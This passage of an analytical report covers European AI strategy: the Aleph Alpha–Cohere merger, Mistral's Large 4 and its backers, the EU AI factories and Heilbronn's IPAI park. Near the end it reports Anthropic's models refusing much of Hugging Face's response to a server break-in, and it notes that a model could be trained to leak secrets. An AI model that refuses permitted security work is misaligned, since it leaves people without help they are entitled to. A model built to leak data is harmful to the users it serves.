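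In September 2024 Aleph Alpha turned to PhariaAI, a platform that companies use to build AI applications and that can also run models from other developers. The company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, argued that a purely European language model was no longer a viable business. Schwarz Digits began offering PhariaAI on its STACKIT cloud in 2025 and advertised it as sovereign German AI. That description is accurate for the platform and the cloud, but not for the whole system if a customer runs an American or Chinese model on it.

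Schwarz gained influence over Aleph Alpha as the company retreated. It held about 20% of Aleph Alpha, and in August 2025 Reto Spoerri, who had run Lidl's online business, became co-chief executive. Andrulis had to step down as chief executive in October. Aleph Alpha cut around 50 jobs in early 2026, and Andrulis left the company. The Decoder cites a report in the Swiss newspaper NZZ that the company had pushed him out. Andrulis declined to comment on Schwarz's role.

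Aleph Alpha still develops models, but it now makes smaller ones, which cost less to train and run, for companies and public authorities. In October 2026 it released one called Kolibri for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

### The merger with Cohere

On 24 April 2026 Aleph Alpha and Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models to businesses, announced that they would combine. The German and Canadian governments had laid the political groundwork. In February their digital ministers signed a declaration on AI and launched an alliance on advanced technologies, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Both ministers attended the deal's announcement.

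Cohere is in effect buying Aleph Alpha, though the companies describe the deal as a merger. Cohere's shareholders will receive around 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's around 10%, according to a Handelsblatt report cited by Reuters (Mukherjee and Ersen, 2026). Schwarz promised €500 million in "structured financing" for Cohere's next funding round, and the combined company will offer its services on STACKIT. The deal therefore gives Schwarz Digits a large cloud customer as well as a financial stake.

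Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a binding agreement on 16 September. The combined company will keep the name Cohere, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre in Heidelberg. Two Aleph Alpha managers will join its leadership, Ilhan Scheer as chief operating officer and Samuel Weinbach as chief research officer, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026). The deal still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected to complete it later in 2026. By early December there was no public confirmation that they had.

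The financing moved faster, and at the end of October dpa-AFX's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) reported that Cohere had completed its funding round. Dina's *'Frontier fatalism'* (2026) gives the target as C$7 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, and lists the Canadian state and Nvidia as backers along with Schwarz. It is unclear how much Schwarz finally invested. The dpa-AFX headline puts the amount in the billions, while Rhein-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) describes it only as "big".

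### Who will control the models?

Schwarz will have some influence over Cohere but is unlikely to control it. Its fifth of Aleph Alpha would become about 2% of the combined company, and €500 million would buy roughly another 2% at October's valuation. Even investing €2 billion would bring the total to about 11%. These are rough estimates, because structured financing can include loans or special rights. A lead investor can also negotiate a board seat or a veto, and Cohere will depend on Schwarz for its cloud services in Europe.

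The companies have also not made clear who will own Aleph Alpha's models and software. In an ordinary takeover, the German company would still legally own them but become a Cohere subsidiary, so managers answering to Cohere's shareholders would decide how to use them.

Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". A strong safeguard would give German customers a permanent licence to the models they use, or give the German government a say if an American company tried to buy Cohere. A promise to keep offices and researchers in Germany would be weaker, since a later owner could keep the offices and still change the terms. In April, heise online's *AI Collaboration* noted that no standard rules existed for securing European interests in such a company, although a planned EU law on cloud and AI could set criteria for suppliers to public authorities.

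Critics of the deal object that Germany has sold its best-known AI developer. Heise online expects the Canadians to "clearly have the say", and The Decoder sees the takeover as plain evidence of Europe's dependence on foreign AI. This directly concerns German authorities, because Aleph Alpha has contracts with the federal digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg. After the merger, prices and products for these customers could be decided in Toronto.

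The first argument for the deal is that there are few alternatives. Riehl counts only Cohere and the French company Mistral as leading AI laboratories outside the United States and China. The federal digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, hopes that research from Heidelberg and Toronto will produce a global competitor. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, says Aleph Alpha contributes experience with small models and European languages. In *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, Goldman (2026) describes the deal as an attempt by smaller powers to pool their resources, but also says that Cohere has struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

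The second reading is somewhat more persuasive, mainly because Aleph Alpha had abandoned large models eighteen months before the deal. Germany is therefore giving up control of a specialist supplier rather than a serious rival to OpenAI. In return, German authorities get a larger supplier over which the US government has less direct power than it has over an American one. They still don't get full independence from the United States, because Cohere has offices there and Nvidia is one of its investors.

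How a customer uses the models will matter more than where Cohere has its headquarters. If a ministry runs a model on STACKIT and Cohere has no access to the system, Cohere has no data to hand over. If the ministry also has a permanent right to use that version, it can keep using the model even after a dispute, but it would lose future updates, which is serious in a field that changes this quickly.

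### Is sovereignty a sales argument?

Schwarz Group's promotion of digital sovereignty partly serves its own business. DW writes that Wagner's appeals to digital sovereignty sound at times "a little like a PR strategy", and heise online points out that Schwarz benefits when customers turn away from American and Chinese providers. The group is open about the commercial opportunity. Its announcement of the Cohere deal cites a McKinsey estimate that sovereign AI could account for nearly $600 billion of a market worth more than $1 trillion a year.

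Wagner's reply to DW about market demand addressed the company's size but not the charge of PR. Müller and Schumann come closer to answering that charge when they say Europe needs investment in infrastructure to shape AI according to its own values. Schwarz's spending is better evidence against it than either statement, because a company interested only in publicity would hardly commit €11 billion, five times the annual revenue of its IT division, to one data centre.

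The commercial motive also benefits customers, because it gives Schwarz a reason to keep STACKIT running after politicians lose interest in sovereignty, as long as the business is profitable. But the whole product may come to be called "sovereign" when only some layers are. A buyer can guard against this by asking Schwarz who made the chips, who owns the model and what would still work if the chipmaker or the model's owner withdrew.

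## How does IPAI compare with Mistral in France and the EU's AI factories?

Mistral, a Paris company, develops large AI models, the EU's AI factories give researchers and companies time on public supercomputers, and IPAI helps companies put AI to use. Mistral has come closest to an independent European model, but its best model trails the leading American and Chinese ones, and the company trains its models on American chips.

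### What Mistral makes and how good it is

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta. The company sells an AI agent called Vibe, coding tools, programs that read documents or produce speech, and a service that lets customers train their own models. It also rents out computing power. More than 125 large companies use its products, including Airbus and HSBC, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

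Mistral released a preview of its newest large model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. In independent tests, the preview ranked as the best model from outside the US and China, though several Chinese open-weight models did better (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*).

The finished version of Large 4 is in much the same position. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. The best models with published weights, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Large 4 scores 26.

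Large 4 does better in coding. On a separate index of coding agents, it is level with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and processes 47% less text per task, which makes it cheaper to run. But Mistral claims more than its results support. In an interview for *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, called Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". In Mistral's own cybersecurity comparison, Large 4 scores 51%, behind two Chinese open-weight models with 56% and 57%. Mistral also reports a narrow lead over DeepSeek on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, 19.7% against 19.3%, while Artificial Analysis measured 28% for a version of DeepSeek's model in its own test set-up.

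A German manufacturer can download Large 4, adapt it and run it on its own servers without paying Mistral. A cloud provider such as STACKIT would need a commercial licence from Mistral to sell the model as a service. Large 4 is expensive to run. It has about a trillion parameters and needs roughly a terabyte of memory even at one byte per parameter. That requires a server with several top-end GPUs, so most smaller companies would have to rent access.

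### Who owns Mistral, and what it runs on

The Dutch chip-machine maker ASML became Mistral's main shareholder in September 2025. It paid €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11%, according to Reuters' *Europe’s most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025). A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The new shares make up about a seventh of the company, so ASML's percentage stake will have shrunk unless it bought enough of them to maintain it.

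Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the 2026 round. The American investors include Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and funds managed by BlackRock. The European investors include the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission started to finance fast-growing technology companies.

Foreign minority investors threaten French control of Mistral less than a sale of the whole company would. France can block a foreign takeover of an AI developer on security grounds. Germany has similar powers, but its government supported Aleph Alpha's merger with Cohere.

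Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors in its own data centres. Stock put the size of the cluster at 10 megawatts and called this "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Telekom's data centre in Munich opened with about 10,000 Nvidia chips, and the supercomputer in Jülich has about 24,000 of an older type. Germany therefore already has more AI hardware than Mistral used for Large 4, but it has no company that uses it to train comparable models. Aleph Alpha's retreat suggests that research staff and patient investors have been at least as scarce as chips.

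Mistral says it is the only AI company that builds open-weight models, the infrastructure they run on and the products based on them, though Alibaba does much the same in China. Mistral still depends on Nvidia's chips, so an American export ban on them would affect it as much as it would Schwarz.

### How the French state supports it

President Emmanuel Macron has personally promoted Mistral. In a television interview in February 2025, he told viewers to download its chatbot, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. The American Bazaar reports that he later called Mistral's partnership with Nvidia on a French AI cloud a "game changer" for the country's technological independence. However, the chips come from Nvidia, an American company.

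Public purchasing probably matters more to Mistral than publicity. In June 2026 the French government barred civil servants from using services such as ChatGPT and required them to use a French model, according to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026). L'Informaticien reports in *L'État va investir 655 M€ dans l'IA pour la fonction publique* that the state plans to invest €655 million in AI for the public service. That money has to cover AI across the administration, so it isn't a subsidy for Mistral, but Mistral is the most obvious French supplier of models.

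Mistral also reaches public bodies through Numspot, a cloud company that the public investor Banque des Territoires founded with Bouygues Telecom, Dassault Systèmes and Docaposte. Numspot plans to offer Mistral's models on a platform that meets SecNumCloud, the French security standard for sensitive data, according to LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026).

On 10 September 2026 two ministers signed a pact with the French software industry to speed up the state's use of sovereign AI and cloud services. Hexatrust, an association of French security and cloud companies, also signed. Its president said the pact would not replace actual orders and that only results count, according to LeMagIT's *Pacte numérique et IA* (2026).

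### What surrounds Mistral in Paris

Mistral grew out of research already under way in Paris. Mensch and Lample studied at École Polytechnique and Lacroix at École Normale Supérieure, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). Meta's AI laboratory in the city, which opened in 2015, trained many French researchers, and Google has a laboratory there too. The non-profit laboratory Kyutai, which French billionaires helped fund, publishes its models openly. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, chose Paris for his own company, AMI Labs.

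Start-ups in Paris can find office space at Station F, a former railway depot with room for about 1,000 of them, and money from Bpifrance and private funds such as Eurazeo. Heilbronn is trying to build a similar mix of researchers, founders and investors in a much smaller city, with a single donor paying for much of the effort.

### How an AI factory works

The EU selects AI factories through EuroHPC. There are 19 factories and 13 "antennas", which are smaller support centres that connect users to a factory elsewhere (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC typically pays up to half the cost of a new supercomputer, and the host country and its partners pay the rest.

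Researchers, public bodies and companies anywhere in Europe can apply for computing time. Start-ups and small and medium-sized companies get free support tailored to their project, such as help with choosing a model, preparing data or moving a program to a supercomputer. Companies that want to run an ordinary commercial service on the machines must pay.

When EuroHPC opened the AI factories to companies in 2025, it offered up to 5,000 free GPU hours for beginners and up to 50,000 through a fast procedure that takes a few days. One GPU hour is one processor working for an hour. Larger projects go through a longer review. A company could use 50,000 hours to adapt an existing model to its own documents, running about 70 processors for a month. Mistral's cluster can do the same amount of computing in about 13 hours.

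Jülich, in western Germany, has the most powerful computer, JUPITER, which Chancellor Merz inaugurated in September 2025. The computer and its first six years of operation cost about €500 million. EuroHPC pays half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each. AI users share JUPITER with climate researchers, physicists and others. The AI factory also plans a separate module, JARVIS, for running trained models.

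HammerHAI, the AI factory in Stuttgart, started in 2025 with a budget of about €85 million. Its partners include computing centres in Karlsruhe, Göttingen and near Munich. Its own AI supercomputer was due in 2026, and until it is running, users can work on the partners' existing systems. HammerHAI is the obvious AI factory for IPAI's smaller members because Stuttgart is about 50 kilometres from Heilbronn.

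Each site has its own services and procedures, which makes it harder for a company to move from one to another. In April 2026 EuroHPC invited proposals for a three-year project to set common standards and connect the factories' data collections. The project has a budget of €25 million, half of it from the EU.

### Telekom's private "AI factory" in Munich

Deutsche Telekom also calls its Munich data centre an AI factory, but it is not part of the EU programme. Telekom owns it and sells capacity to customers. The first stage cost about €1 billion, opened in February 2026 and has since sold out. In November Telekom announced it would double the number of chips for just under €250 million, as Bernhard reports. The site's power will rise from 12 to 20 megawatts, according to *DT pumps €250m into AI factory expansion* (Le Maistre, 2026).

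Siemens and Daimler Truck are among the customers. Daimler Truck can now test new vehicle functions in less than a day instead of seven, according to Ferri Abolhassan, the Telekom board member in charge. A German research project is also training a language model called Soofi there, so Germany has not entirely given up on building its own models.

Abolhassan said the difficult part was finding enough paying customers. Medium-sized companies in particular need advice because it is not easy to turn a general model into an industrial application. Telekom has a commercial interest in presenting itself as the adviser, but its experience supports IPAI's basic idea that many companies need help before they can use AI.

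### The three side by side

| | IPAI | Mistral | EU AI factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces | Advice, training, joint projects, workspace | AI models, software, cloud services | Computing time and technical support |
| Controlled by | Private operating companies, probably on the Schwarz side | Its founders and private shareholders | EuroHPC, host countries and computing centres |
| Public money | Up to €50 million from the state, plus roads from the city | Minority investments from Bpifrance and Luxembourg; government contracts | Nearly all funding, including about €500 million for JUPITER |
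| Private money | At least as much as the state; total undisclosed | Most of the €3 billion raised in 2026 | Little |
| Computing power | No large computer | 3,800 processors used for Large 4 | About 24,000 processors in Jülich |
| Chip supplier | Depends on the partner | Nvidia | Mostly Nvidia, some AMD |
| Results so far | About 140 companies and partners; campus opens from late 2027 | Large 4; more than 125 large customers | 19 sites selected; JUPITER running, some machines still to come |

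The results of the three efforts are hard to compare. Independent testers can measure the performance of Mistral's models, and the speed of an AI factory's supercomputer is known. IPAI's membership count is weak evidence that it works, because a company can join without putting any AI product into use. It would be better to count the members' projects that reach customers or daily operation, and to estimate how many would have done so without IPAI.

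### Build models, share computers or spread their use?

France backs a company that builds models, the EU pays for shared computing, and Heilbronn works to get companies to use AI. These roles overlap. The French rule for civil servants both protects data and creates demand, and Telekom and Schwarz are building computing capacity in Germany without waiting for the EU.

France's approach looked stronger after June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its best models for nearly three weeks. Stock argues that nobody can cut off a model once its weights are public, which is true of copies companies have already downloaded.

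Open-weight models can also help when closed models refuse a task. In July the AI platform Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to a break-in on its servers, but the models' safety rules blocked much of the work. Its team solved this by switching to an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Chinese company. Stock warns that China could restrict exports of its models too, and that a developer could train a model to leak secrets. He is selling a competing product, but a European alternative would reduce both risks.

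The main objection to the French approach is that it concentrates money and political hopes on a company that is behind its competitors. A ministry that has to use a French model may get worse results than it would with a foreign one, and could become as dependent on Mistral as it was on OpenAI. Open weights reduce that dependence, since another provider could run the model under licence, but they don't improve the results.

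A public computer that serves hundreds of projects does not depend on any one of them succeeding. It also gives universities and start-ups with ten employees access to a machine like JUPITER, which they could never buy themselves. But temporary computing time does not give a start-up the permanent capacity it needs once it has customers. If it then moves to Amazon's cloud, European taxpayers will have paid for the experiment while an American provider earns the long-term revenue. Spreading the money over 19 sites wins political support but means fewer large machines.

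IPAI's approach suits the strengths of German industry. Goldman reports that Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that countries other than the US and China need to find a niche in AI. For Germany, using AI in machines, cars and factories is a more plausible niche than competing with OpenAI on general models. IPAI's approach also costs taxpayers little, and a company that uses AI well benefits whether the best model comes from Paris, California or Hangzhou.

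But wider use can deepen dependence if the models are foreign. Suppose a machine builder develops a maintenance assistant on an American model. Its engineers tailor their prompts to that model, connect it to company databases through the supplier's tools and train staff to use it. After two years the company is more productive, but switching models would mean redoing much of this work and retesting the product. If hundreds of companies do the same, losing access to American models could stop production, where earlier it would have been an inconvenience.

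This objection is serious, but it is weaker for a company that keeps its data and software separate from the model, because that company can replace the model more easily. European developers also need customers, and Mistral needs others besides the French state. If IPAI's members buy European models or cloud services, they will help pay for the layers in which Europe is weak.

### Where they cooperate

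These efforts are linked mostly by companies that take part in several of them. SAP is a member of IPAI. In November 2025, it agreed with Mistral and the French and German governments to work on AI for public administration. Bull built JUPITER and has signed a memorandum with Schwarz Digits. IPAI's smaller members can apply to the AI factories for free computing time like any other European company, and IPAI could help them apply.

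Schwarz, IPAI's main investor, has also invested in Cohere, a rival of Mistral that sells models to many of the same banks, manufacturers and ministries. Schwarz therefore has a financial reason to prefer Cohere on STACKIT, although offering both would give its customers more choice. The French and German governments promote joint digital sovereignty, but their countries' best-known corporate investors in AI models back competing companies.

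### Is IPAI "Europe's largest"?

Supporters and journalists often say that IPAI is, or will become, Europe's largest AI park or ecosystem. Whether this is true depends on what they count.

The claim is most plausible for land area. A 30-hectare campus planned specifically for AI would be unusually large, and the 5,000 planned workers would make it a substantial site, but most of it has not been built yet. The research district of Paris-Saclay, where École Polytechnique is based, is far larger, although it covers all of science and engineering.

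IPAI's network has about 140 companies, fewer than Station F, whose start-ups work in many fields besides AI. Cyber Valley, a research network around Stuttgart and Tübingen in the same state as IPAI, calls itself Europe's largest AI research consortium. IPAI does not lead in computing power or models either. The unconfirmed €3 billion for the whole park is only about as much as Mistral raised in a single funding round.

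IPAI can fairly be described as one of the largest planned campuses for applied AI in Europe, but as "Europe's largest AI ecosystem" only if the Schwarz Group's separate data centres are included.
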